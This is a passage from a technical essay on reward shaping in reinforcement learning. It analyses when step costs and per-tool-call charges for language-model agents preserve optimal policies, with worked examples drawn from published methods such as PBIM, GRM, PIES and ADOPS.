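The initial potential, c/(1 − γ) + K, contains the same K, so K cancels out of the total. The charges over T steps therefore add up to −c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), the same as without the clock.

All of these potentials look as if they should fall under a theorem about potentials that vary with time, which Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved. Earlier proofs had assumed a fixed potential, although researchers were already revising potentials while their agents learned. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a shaping reward of the form

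F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

leaves the optimal policies unchanged if each potential is the one in force when the agent was in that state. The potential added on arrival is then also the one subtracted on departure, and the two cancel. Software can easily break this pairing. Many agents learn from stored copies of past steps, and Bahrpeyma warns that recomputing only the arrival potential of a stored step, with a later version of Φ, destroys the cancellation.

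Devlin and Kudenko also tested a potential that never converges. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a task reward of −1 per step and +100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential for that state at random between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the state's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, both groups of agents learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

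These erratic potentials are harmless because their end term doesn't, on average, favour one route to the goal over another. In the first version the average potential is 25 wherever and whenever a run ends, and in the second it is 0 at the goal. This reasoning doesn't apply to the clock potential, which is regular but has an end term that changes with every extra step.

The 2012 proof sums the rewards of an endless run and leaves out the end term. Bahrpeyma restates the theorem with the conditions that justify this omission. The discount factor must be below 1, and the task must be either continuing, with potentials that stay within fixed bounds, or episodic, with a terminal potential that doesn't depend on the preceding action and is usually zero. The episodic condition must be read strictly because the whole end term, including its discount γ^T, has to be independent of the policy. A shared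 nonzero terminal potential therefore isn't enough when run lengths vary.

For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, c/(1 − γ) is 1. The choices of K compare as follows, where L is a fixed number of steps.

| K | Potential at time t | Continuing task | Episodic task with runs of varying length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 at all times | Meets the conditions | End term is 0.99^T |
| −1 | 0 at the start, about −23,000 after 1,000 steps | Unbounded | End term is 0.99^T − 1 |
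| −0.99^L | Positive before step L, 0 at L, negative afterwards | Unbounded | End term is 0 only for runs that end at step L |

The second row, the discounted version of −ct, adds up the step costs so far, each scaled up to offset discounting. Every K other than 0 gives an unbounded potential. The step cost is still harmless in a continuing task, because K = 0 gives the same rewards and meets the conditions. In an episodic task no K works, because none of these potentials is 0 at more than one time.

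We can still force the potential to 0 at the end of each run, and K then determines what happens on the last step. In the quitting example at γ = 0.99 and c = 0.05, K = 0 gives the final charge of 5 derived earlier, and both options total −5. With K = −5, the attempt instead gets a refund of 0.364 on its last step, which is the 0.35 it was charged, scaled up to offset discounting, and both options total 0. An agent that is still learning sees very different rewards under the two versions, but neither gives it a lasting reason to hurry.

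### Fixed run lengths and time limits

The clock is harmless if every policy produces runs of the same length L. The end term is then the same for all of them, and the last row of the table gives a potential that is 0 when the run ends. Without discounting, this potential is c(L − t), or c for each step remaining. It extends the potential from the form-filling example to tasks with loops. If the bicycle's run always lasts 20 steps, and it waits at the goal after arriving, the step costs total 20c whatever it does.

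A time limit doesn't have this effect if runs can also end sooner. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes Mountain Car as a task in which an episode ends before the 200-step limit if the car reaches the goal. At −1 per step without discounting, a car that reaches the goal at step 120 has a return of −120, and one that never reaches it has −200. The agent has only that difference to learn from. If the run continued to step 200 after the car reached the goal, still at −1 per step, every policy would have a return of −200, and the reward would no longer favor reaching the goal.

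A limit bounds the potential −ct because the clock can't pass L, but boundedness is the condition for continuing tasks. In an episodic task, the end term can still depend on the policy. An eight-step limit doesn't change the quitting example, because the attempt still takes eight steps and quitting still takes one.

To make the step cost harmless, the designer would have to add the cost of the seven unused steps when the agent quits, so that both options cost 0.40. In general, the last step of a run of length T would cost c(L − T + 1) instead of c. The potential c(L − t), set to 0 at the end of the run, produces these costs. But the step cost then gives the agent no reason to finish early.

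### When the state is the whole transcript

A language model that uses tools chooses each action from a transcript of the task, everything the model has written and every result it has received. We can treat the whole transcript as the state. If the software drops or summarises old text because the transcript has grown too long, the complete record can still serve as the state in the analysis. Besides serving as a clock, this state records which calls the model made and in what order.

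Two different runs can't lead to the same complete transcript. The possible transcripts form a tree, with a single path from the start to each one. On a tree, the equations for a potential always have a solution. We set the potential of the starting transcript to 0 and work outwards, and each transition determines the potential of one new transcript. At γ = 1 this gives

Φ(h) = −(all charges so far in history h).

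If each tool call costs c and nothing else has a cost, Φ falls by c at every call and otherwise stays constant. The same construction works if some tools cost more than others, or if the cost per call doubles after the third call. With discounting, the accumulated cost also grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, as before.

Even the task reward telescopes if Φ(h) is the task reward received so far, but the task reward influences which policy is best. So when the state is the whole transcript, telescoping alone doesn't prove that a reward term leaves the best policy unchanged.

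Suppose that each call carries a penalty of 0.05, and that one policy makes one call before answering and another makes five. Their end terms are −0.05 and −0.25. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the four extra calls raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 75%. The penalty lowers the policies' values from 0.60 and 0.75 to 0.55 and 0.50, so the agent should make only one call. If we give finished transcripts a potential of 0, the answering step adds back 0.05 or 0.25, and the values return to 0.60 and 0.75.

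The test in *Calculus on MDPs* still gives the right result here. With discounting, a finished transcript that loops on itself without further charges must have a potential of 0. The sum of past charges isn't 0, so the charge fails the test.

### Refunding an arbitrary reward

Forbes and colleagues developed the refund into a general method for using intrinsic motivation without letting the agent neglect its task. Intrinsic motivation means extra rewards for things like visiting unfamiliar places. These rewards often depend on the agent's whole history and cannot be expressed through a potential over ordinary states. The group's first method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), gives the extra reward as usual until the last step of an episode and then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and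 colleagues, 2024), extends PBIM to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which can take back each reward earlier.

PBIM rests on an observation similar to the one about transcripts. Let U_t be the discounted total of all extra rewards from step t to the end of the run. Then any extra reward satisfies F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, so it has the potential-based form with Φ = −U. The designer doesn't need to know U in advance, because F_t already equals this difference.

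This potential depends on the future, while the transcript potential depended on the past, so the difficulty moves to the start of the run. If the agent makes three calls at 0.05 each and then answers, with γ = 1, the potentials before the four steps are 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and the potential after the answer is 0. The terminal potential is what Grześ's rule requires, but the shaping rewards still add up to −0.15. The rule isn't enough here because the initial potential of 0.15 depends on how many calls the agent will make.

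Forbes and colleagues therefore require that, for every step t, the expected value of γ^(T−t) Φ_T − Φ_t not depend on the action taken at that step. PBIM satisfies this by setting the terminal potential to −U₀/γ^T. In the example, that potential is 0.15, so answering adds 0.15 and brings the total to 0. At γ = 0.99, the amount added is 0.153 because dividing by γ^T compensates for discounting.

GRM takes back the extra reward on a schedule instead of all at the end. For each reward, a matching function sets the fraction to take back at each later step. The fractions for one reward must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no reward may be taken back before the agent receives it. The extra reward also must not depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues prove that schedules of this kind cover every potential-based reward that meets their condition. They test a simple family of schedules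 that reverse each reward after a fixed delay, or on the last step if that comes first.

Applied to the three-call run without discounting, the methods give these rewards:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge without refund | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| GRM, delay of 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
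| PBIM | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 | 0 |

In the second row, calls 2 and 3 appear free because each new charge coincides with the refund of the previous one. With a delay of 0, each refund would cancel its own charge immediately, so every entry would be zero.

The main test used DoorKey, a small gridworld where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The extra reward for entering a position shrank with each visit during the episode. An agent could still collect some of it by turning on the spot, so with a high enough γ, the best policy included dawdling. In one of the three settings, γ was 0.99, and the average episode length after training was between 35.9 and 37.4 steps for every method, including training without any extra reward.

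In the two settings with γ = 0.995, agents without the extra reward almost never reached the goal. Agents given the unmodified extra reward did reach it, but took 60.5 and 62.0 steps on average. With GRM and a delay of 10, they took about 37 or 38. Agents trained with the basic version of PBIM failed to learn the task in either setting, and those trained with a normalised version, which subtracts the running average of the extra reward on every step but the last, took 51.8 and 51.2 steps. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, which is a poor guide to how much repeated training runs would vary. Small gaps between the refund methods may therefore not mean much, though the gap between 60 steps and 37 is harder to dismiss.

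Basic PBIM can make the last reward of an episode too large. If every earlier step brings a small bonus, the last step brings a large penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid whatever it sees near the end of an episode, including the goal. Longer training should correct this, but 10 million steps weren't enough in DoorKey.

A second test used Cliff Walking, a grid with a 13-step best route along the edge of a cliff. A plain Q-learning agent found this route in about 500 episodes, so an extra reward could only hinder learning. With an unmodified novelty reward, agents took around 4,000 episodes to reach similar returns. The normalised refund methods mostly avoided this delay. But in the final evaluation, only the agents with no extra reward and those trained with a refund delay of 1 took the best route in all ten runs. The guarantee applies to policies that are optimal under the shaped reward,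 and an agent may not reach one in finite training.

A deliberate charge meets the assumptions of both methods, since the charge for a call doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Either method would cancel the charge, because an agent that skipped a call would save 0.05 but lose a refund of 0.05. Normalised PBIM would reduce a constant step cost to 0 at every step, because it subtracts the running average, which is −c, from each step's −c.

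The charge might still affect an agent early in training. Forbes and colleagues regard a long delay before the refund as an advantage, because it makes it harder for the agent to discover that the extra reward cancels out. An agent might therefore make fewer calls for a while, then return to its earlier rate as it learns about the refund. It could also learn to make more calls, since under basic PBIM the runs with the most calls have the largest final rewards. Neither effect would be a sensible way to reduce an agent's calls.

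### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling rewards at the end of an episode when the potential measures information, because what an agent has learned keeps its value after the episode ends. They let the history run on through the whole of training. In their model, a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state includes every state, action and reward the agent has observed so far, across all episodes. A learning algorithm is then itself a policy, because it chooses an action on the basis of that history. The shaping reward is

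F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}),

where φ is a potential over histories.

The first of their two results is about meta-learning, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm on many tasks. A shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithms in every such problem if and only if it has this form. By the earlier argument about transcripts, every reward has some φ that fits the formula, because each history has only one path leading to it. But the proof of sufficiency uses a telescoping sum, which reduces to a constant only if γ^t φ(h_t) also shrinks to zero, as it does when φ is bounded. A constant step cost c over an endless lifetime meets this condition with the constant potential c/(1 − γ), but a running total of optional charges doesn't.

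The second result concerns an ordinary agent learning a single task. If φ is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any margin ε there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the best policy for the task. For example, φ could be the number of different levers an agent has tried out of 100. This number never falls and can't pass 100, so eventually the agent can gain almost nothing more by raising it. The potential for a charge, by contrast, falls with every charge and has no lower bound, and the agent's thousandth call lowers the reward as much as its first.

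A potential φ that has stopped rising can itself produce a step cost. Once φ settles at some value C, the shaping reward is γC − C = −(1 − γ)C on every step. In the lever task, with γ = 0.9, that is −10 per step after the agent has tried all 100 levers, which is harmless because the task never ends. In an episodic task with discounting, it is an ordinary step cost, with the same bonus for ending early. The proof sketch treats φ at the end of the episode as the only term a policy can affect, which is right if all episodes have the same length or γ is 1. Otherwise the policy can also affect how much that term is discounted.

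Lidayan and colleagues tested such a potential in Mountain Car, where episodes vary in length. They first paid the agent at every step for its distance from the bottom of the valley, in either direction. The agent learned to stay away from the goal and keep collecting this reward. When they used the current distance as a potential instead, the agent no longer avoided the goal, but it learned no faster than without shaping. It learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training. Once that record stops changing, discounting leaves a small step cost in this task too, but only reaching the goal can end an episode early, so the cost favours the behaviour the task already rewards.

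## Charges on particular actions

A step cost applies to every action, but designers of agents that use tools or ask people questions often charge only for the tool use or the questions. The shaping reward is then F = −c(a), where c(a) is the amount charged for action a. This per-action charge can fail to have a potential for the same reasons as a step cost, and also for a simpler reason.

### Two ways to reach the same state

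The potential-based form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), depends on the states before and after an action but not on the action itself. If two actions lead from s to the same s′, every potential gives them the same shaping reward.

Suppose an agent needs to know a country's capital, and the state records what it knows. It can ask a search tool, at a charge of 0.05, or look in a document that it already has open, which is free. Both always work, so both lead to the state in which the agent knows the capital. A potential would have to satisfy

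γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = −0.05 and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0

at the same time, which is impossible for any Φ and any γ.

A step cost is harmless in continuing tasks with discounting because a constant potential reproduces it, but this exception doesn't extend to per-action charges. For example, an agent that runs a greenhouse forever might have to read the temperature at every step, either from a paid weather service or from its own thermometer. If each use of the service carries a charge of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the discounted charges for always using the service total 1, while the thermometer carries no charge. A constant potential of 1 would subtract 0.01 at every step, whichever source the agent used. Suppose the task reward favors the service by 0.005 per step, perhaps because its readings also go into a log that the designer values. Always using the service is then better by 0.5 in total, but the charge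 makes it worse by 0.5.

*Calculus on MDPs*, by Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, proves the general point by considering a task reward of zero. Every policy is then optimal and must stay optimal when a safe shaping reward F is added, so F alone must give all policies the same expected return. If F is higher for one of two actions that lead to the same state, a policy that takes the other action has a lower return, so F isn't safe.

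### Comparing routes

Often a charged action leads to a state that no free action reaches in one step. The argument about a shared next state then does not apply, and we need to look at longer routes.

Jenner and his co-authors call a reward function conservative if all endless runs from the same state have the same discounted total, which is the test for a bounded potential from the section on step costs. The term comes from physics, where lifting a stone onto a shelf against gravity takes the same energy along every path. The greenhouse charge is not conservative, since its discounted totals from the same starting state range from 0 to −1.

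Comparing short routes is easier to do by hand. We can take two routes of two steps each, with the same start and end, and subtract one discounted total of F from the other. If F has a potential, both totals equal γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start), so the difference is zero. The routes need equal lengths because a longer one would discount the final potential more. *Calculus on MDPs* calls the pair of routes a diamond and the difference its curl, after a similar quantity in vector calculus.

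Suppose an agent has to convert a price into another currency. It can call a converter and then write the answer, or work out the sum in its notes and then write the answer. The states in the middle differ, since one contains the converter's result and the other the agent's own working. If the state afterwards records only the written answer, the routes meet again, with these totals at γ = 0.99:

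- With the converter: −0.05 + 0.99 × 0 = −0.05
- With the notes: 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0

The difference is −0.05, so no potential fits the charge.

Even two routes with the same calls can have different discounted charges. If an agent has to run a search and save a file, in either order, the charge for the search is 0.05 if it comes first and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 if it comes second. The difference of 0.0005 slightly rewards delaying the search, and it disappears at γ = 1.

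A charge on an action can fit potential-based shaping if the agent can neither avoid it nor change its timing. For example, if every run must begin with a login that carries a charge of 0.05, the shaping function can represent that charge by giving the starting state a potential of 0.05 and all other states a potential of 0.

A single nonzero difference rules out a potential. If every difference is zero, a bounded potential is guaranteed only when any two moves out of the same state can continue to a common state one step later. This holds on an open grid, where right then down reaches the same square as down then right. The proof fills the area between two endless runs with diamonds and adds up their differences. When the state is the whole transcript, there are no diamonds, so only comparing endless runs can detect a harmful charge.

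### What partial knowledge of the environment allows

Knowing which transitions are possible doesn't by itself make a per-action charge safe, just as it doesn't make a step cost safe. For example, it isn't enough to know that a search can't submit the final answer.

*Calculus on MDPs* represents such knowledge as a list of allowed transitions, which includes every transition in the real environment and possibly others. In a grid, for instance, the designer might know that every move goes to a neighbouring square, but not where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves. The paper proves that even with this knowledge, only shaping rewards with a bounded potential are safe in every environment that fits the list, under every task reward.

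The proof assumes that whenever a state has two possible next states, the list allows one action to lead to the first and a different action to lead to the second. The agent might then be able to choose between them, though it need not have that choice in the real environment.

If a shaping reward F is safe, any two endless runs from the same state have the same discounted total of F. The proof uses an environment in which the agent can follow either run with certainty and the task reward is zero. All actions in a state must then be equally good under F, including the ones that follow the first run. The value of the starting state therefore equals the first F on that run plus γ times the value of the next state. Repeating this step along the run shows that the starting value equals the run's discounted total. The same is true of the second run, so the two totals are equal.

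In the currency example, the designer may know that the converter only returns a number and that the agent must still write the answer. That isn't enough to make the charge potential-based, because the agent may be able to use its notes instead of the converter. The argument is simpler when two actions lead to the same next state, because it doesn't need the assumption that the agent can choose between next states.

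A charge can be safe without a potential when its size depends only on chance. Suppose every run begins with a required lookup, which has a charge of 0.05 if the provider has to fetch the page and no charge if it has a stored copy. If nothing else has a charge, runs from the same start have different totals, so no bounded potential exists. The charge is still safe because the agent has only one action at that point and can't influence the amount.

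### Potentials that depend on the action

Since ordinary potentials ignore the action, an obvious response is to include it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace this extension to Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, who gave every pair of state and action its own potential. In its look-ahead version, the shaping reward is

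F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next, in s′.

To reproduce a per-action charge, this expression has to equal −c(a) for every next action a′. If only a′ changes while s, a and s′ stay fixed, the charge for the action already taken stays the same, so Φ(s′, a′) can't change either. The potential must therefore be the same for all actions in s′, which *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls uniform advice. This is true of every state the agent can enter, so Φ depends only on the state in all of them, and the contradiction between the search tool and the open document returns.

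Potentials can differ between actions only in a starting state that the agent never re-enters. Suppose an agent decides at the start whether to call a tool and then answers. If we set Φ(start, call) = 0.05 and every other potential to 0, calling has a shaping reward of −0.05 and answering without a call has a shaping reward of 0, which matches a charge of 0.05 for the call.

But potentials that depend on the action can change the ranking of actions. Shaping with ordinary potentials lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), while shaping with these lowers each action's value by its own Φ(s, a). If calling is worth 0.75 under the task reward and answering at once is worth 0.72, the agent learns shaped values of 0.70 and 0.72 and prefers to answer at once.

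The method therefore adds the potential back when the agent chooses an action. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the value learned with shaping. The sums are again 0.75 and 0.72, and the agent makes the call. Adding the potential back cancels the charge, which restores policy invariance.

### Learning a potential from the charge

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let an expert reward particular actions directly and still keep the guarantee. Potentials are awkward for this because the shaping reward depends on the difference between successive potentials. If an expert sets the potential of an action to 1 in two states, and the action leads from one to the other, then an agent that takes it twice in a row without discounting gets a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first use, which removes the encouragement the expert intended.

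Their method takes any reward the expert chooses, here F = −c(a), and reverses its sign. While learning the task, the agent also learns a second table of values, Φ, from the reversed reward. For a tool charge, Φ(s, a) comes to estimate all the charges the agent will incur from taking a in s and then following its current policy. The method uses the current estimates as potentials, so the potentials change as the agent learns.

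Once Φ is accurate, it equals the charge for the current action plus γ times the average Φ of the next state and action, so the average of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is −c(a). The method avoids the contradiction above because it reproduces the charge only on average over next states and actions, not for each next action separately.

Suppose γ = 1 and an agent calls a tool once, then half the time calls it again before answering. After the first call, Φ is 0.05 for calling again and 0 for answering, which averages 0.025. Φ for the first call is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The shaping reward for the first call is 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025 if a second call follows and 0 − 0.075 = −0.075 if not, which averages to the intended −0.05.

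The paper's claim of policy invariance depends on the correction for action-dependent potentials. According to its derivation, shaping lowers each action's value by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a). If every entry of Φ starts at 0, no correction is needed, and the agent can pick the action with the highest shaped value.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the mistake. From time t onward, the shaping rewards telescope to minus the potential at time t, not minus the potential at the start of training. The formula with Φ₀ is therefore right only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. After that, learning has changed Φ, so starting it at 0 no longer removes the difference.

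The claim also conflicts with another result in the 2015 paper. If the learned shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average, each policy has the same expected return as it would if the designer had added the expert's reward directly. Adding the expert's reward directly can change which policy is best, so the learned shaping reward can too.

The original experiments were unlikely to reveal this, because a test of invariance needs advice that conflicts with the task, and the advice in both experiments pointed towards the goal. In one, an agent crossed a 20 × 20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the expert gave it a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, agents that received this bonus directly pursued the goal less and less, while those with the learned potential reached it sooner than agents without advice. The other experiment was on balancing a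 pole.

Behboudian and colleagues ran such a test on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.3. Their "bad expert" gave the agent 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, and more exploration at the start of training didn't help. Agents that added the current potential when choosing actions found it.

However, when a good expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The team attributes this to the changing potentials. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the latest value, which the agent adds when choosing an action, is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction therefore subtracts more than the advice added, and good actions look worse than they are.

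The signs are reversed for a charge. Φ starts at 0 and rises towards the total of future charges, so the correction can add back more than the charges took away. A charged call may then look too attractive for part of training, which is the opposite of what the designer intended.

### Fading the charge out

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and keeps the advice in the separate table Φ. When it chooses an action, it maximises

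Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ is a weight that starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on the task reward alone.

In the earlier example, a call is worth 0.75, an immediate answer is worth 0.72, and the charge is 0.05. At first the agent compares 0.70 with 0.72 and doesn't call. If ξ falls by 0.01 per episode, the call becomes the better choice after about 40 episodes, when its weighted charge drops below its 0.03 advantage over the immediate answer. After 100 episodes the charge is zero.

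In the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on the large grid and on a pole-balancing task. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the team tuned the rate of fading separately for each task and kind of advice. On the small grid, the best setting faded bad advice out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, a choice a designer can't make without knowing whether the advice is good.

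When a designer fades out a per-action charge, the guarantee applies only once the charge is gone. Fading might still suit a designer who wants an agent to try methods with low charges first and learn later which calls are worth making. It can't produce a final agent that makes fewer calls than the task reward alone would justify, unless training stops before the agent has adjusted to the charge's removal.

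### Adjusting the charge for each action

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that an extra reward can depend on the action and still be harmless. For example, an extra reward equal to the task reward doubles everything the agent receives and leaves the best policies unchanged, even though it doesn't meet the conditions of the refund methods discussed earlier. This doesn't contradict the necessity theorem, because the theorem requires one fixed F to be safe under every task reward, while F in this example changes with the task reward.

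The paper's method, ADOPS, uses what the agent has learned about the task to adjust the extra reward. It keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the extra reward still to come. Let V_E and V_I be the expected totals of each under the current policy, and let Q_E be the expected task return from taking a particular action now. The level of extra reward at which that action would be exactly as good overall as the current policy is

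B = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′).

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS reduces the extra reward, where necessary, to slightly below B. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the extra reward to B if it was lower. In all other cases, ADOPS leaves the extra reward unchanged.

Unlike the refund methods, this method works in tasks that never end and with extra rewards that depend on later actions, but it needs accurate estimates. The proof also assumes that training never settles on an "unstable" policy. Roughly, a policy is unstable if changing its action in one state would be at least as good whether the agent follows the original policy or the changed one, and strictly better in one of those cases.

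The main test used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores by accident. The extra reward came from Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents with the unmodified RND reward were the baseline, and the other methods were designed to improve on it without changing which policies are best.

- PBIM, which takes back the extra reward at the end of the episode, never scored at all. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the final correction can grow by a factor of around 10¹⁹. The agents learned to stand still. (This was one run for each version.)
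- GRM, which takes rewards back sooner, did best with a delay of a single step, but both versions still scored significantly below the baseline over 10 runs each.
- PIES did well at first. Its score fell sharply as the extra reward approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered.
- ADOPS clearly beat PIES over 20 runs of each. A variant that introduces the adjustments gradually, as the estimates improve, also beat the RND baseline, with p = 0.038.

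With so many comparisons, a p-value of 0.038 is only modest evidence of an improvement over RND. The collapse of PIES is also specific to a bonus that agents needed to find any task reward. Removing a tool charge halfway through training would probably have a milder effect, because the agent can find the task reward without the charge.

The table shows how much of a tool charge would remain under ADOPS for an agent that makes a single decision. The agent either calls a tool, for a charge of 0.05, or answers immediately, and there are no later charges. The table uses the version of ADOPS with exact values for the best policy.

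| Task value: call | Task value: answer at once | Adjusted extra reward: call | Adjusted extra reward: answer at once | Totals: call, answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.05 | Just below −0.02 | 0.70, just below 0.70 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.65, 0.72 |

The full charge stays in the last row, where the agent shouldn't call anyway. In the first row the call also keeps its charge, but answering at once now has a penalty just large enough to keep calling the better choice. The call's advantage shrinks from 0.03 to a tiny margin, set to 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. An agent with imperfect estimates may not be able to detect so small a difference, so the best policy could be harder to learn than with no charge.

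In the middle row, the call adds nothing to the task, and ADOPS removes its entire charge. Many designers would want the charge to make the agent prefer the uncharged action in this case. Policy invariance rules that out, because every policy that was optimal under the task reward must remain optimal, including one that makes a useless call.

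## How a charge changes which policy is best

A charge without a potential can change which policy is best, and the direction of the change is predictable. We can take γ = 1 and finitely many deterministic policies, all of which eventually end their runs. Let J(π) be the expected task return of policy π and N(π) its count, the expected number of charged steps or actions. If each one costs c, the agent maximises

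J(π) − cN(π).

In a given environment J(π) and N(π) are fixed, and the designer chooses only c. As c rises, the value of each policy falls along a straight line that starts at J(π) and drops by N(π) for every unit of c. The best policy at any c is the one whose line is highest there. (A policy that picks at random between others only averages their values, so it can't beat the best of them. With discounting, the same reasoning works if N counts later actions for less.)

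### What happens as the charge rises

Let π be a best policy at charge c, and π′ a best policy at a higher charge c′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own charge:

```
J(π)  − c N(π)    ≥  J(π′) − c N(π′)

J(π′) − c′ N(π′)  ≥  J(π)  − c′ N(π)
```

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves (c′ − c)(N(π) − N(π′)) ≥ 0, so N(π′) can't exceed N(π). The upper line then gives J(π) − J(π′) ≥ c(N(π) − N(π′)) ≥ 0, so J(π′) can't exceed J(π). Raising the charge therefore never increases the best policy's count or its task return.

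This result is about the best policies, which training may not find. A charge that helps exploration can still raise the return an agent gets in practice. The count includes only the actions the designer charges for, so a charge on searches may well lead the agent to take more uncharged steps, such as rereading documents it already has.

As the charge per call, c, rises, the best number of calls can drop by more than one at a time. Say an agent succeeds 50% of the time with no calls, 55% with one call and 80% with two, because the second call is of little use without the first. Two calls are best when c is below 0.15, and no calls are best when it is above 0.15. At c = 0.15 both options are worth 0.50, while a single call is worth only 0.40. No flat charge per call makes one call best. A designer who wants exactly one call needs a cap, or a charge that grows with the number of calls, such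 as nothing for the first and 0.30 for the second.

### The largest harmless charge

Let J* be the highest task return of any policy, and N* the smallest count among the policies that achieve it. A policy π with a count below N* must have a lower task return, but it loses less for every unit of c. It overtakes once c exceeds

(J* − J(π)) / (N* − N(π)),

which is the task return it gives up per action saved. The smallest of these ratios is the largest harmless charge. A policy with a count of N* or more can't overtake, because its line starts no higher and falls at least as fast.

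Below the threshold, the charge only breaks ties. If several policies achieve J*, only those that do so with N* actions remain optimal. This is slightly weaker than policy invariance because the charge removes some policies from the optimal set, but every policy that remains was already optimal for the task.

In the quitting example, an attempt gains 0.3 and takes 7 more steps than quitting. Quitting becomes the better policy once the step cost exceeds 0.3/7, or about 0.043, so the step cost of 0.05 was only a little too high. On the four-place road, a step cost of any size leaves the best policy unchanged, because nothing reaches the goal in fewer moves than the straight ride.

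Above the threshold, we can still limit the damage. If the best policy at charge c has task return J_c and count N_c, then J_c − cN_c is at least J* − cN*, so

J* − J_c ≤ c(N* − N_c).

A charge of c per action lowers the best policy's task return by at most c times the number of actions saved. With a charge of 0.05, an agent that makes two fewer calls per run loses at most 0.10 in task return.

### One charge for many tasks

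A charge can leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task without contradicting the 1999 theorem. In the theorem, we fix the charge and then choose a task where it changes the best policy, whereas here we start with the task and look for a small enough charge. A charge of c = 0.001 is safe in the quitting example, but not in a task where one extra call raises the chance of success by 0.0005.

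When an agent trains on many tasks with the same charge and can tell them apart, it can choose separately in each. The largest harmless charge for the whole collection is therefore the smallest threshold of any task in it. How often a task comes up doesn't change this limit. If a type of question makes up a thousandth of the training set, its lost return and its saved calls are both scaled by a thousandth, so their ratio stays the same.

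For example, suppose each question allows one call, and the gains in success from calling are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The smallest gain averages about 0.036 among 10 randomly drawn questions and about 0.0004 among 1,000. If a designer keeps adding varied questions, any given charge will eventually exceed the gain on one of them, making it better not to call on that question.

The loss in accuracy may still be tiny. With the same spread of gains and a charge of 0.01, the best policy skips the call on one question in 40. It loses an average of 0.005 on each of these, so overall accuracy falls by about 0.0001. Doubling the charge doubles both the number of questions affected and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples. If the gains vary enough across questions, almost any charge changes the best policy, but a small charge changes it only on questions where the call would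 add very little accuracy.

### Three types of question

In a smaller example, an agent gets three equally common types of question and may make one tool call before answering. The call raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.02 on type A, 0.10 on type B and 0.40 on type C. A correct answer gives a reward of 1, and making the call subtracts a charge of c.

| Charge c | Types on which the agent calls | Calls per 100 questions | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
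|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | B and C | 67 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | C | 33 | 4.0 |

The agent makes a call only if its expected gain exceeds the charge c, so the largest harmless charge is 0.02. There are eight ways to choose which types get a call, but only four are best for some positive charge, because the agent always drops the least useful calls first. Dropping the calls on A loses 0.67 points, and dropping those on B loses another 3.33. If the charge is above 0.40, the agent also drops the calls on C and loses another 13.3 points.

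Whether a charge changes the best policy depends on the gain from the call, which may have little to do with how hard the question is. The gain can be 0.02 because the agent already knows the answer 97% of the time, or because the tool rarely finds anything useful.

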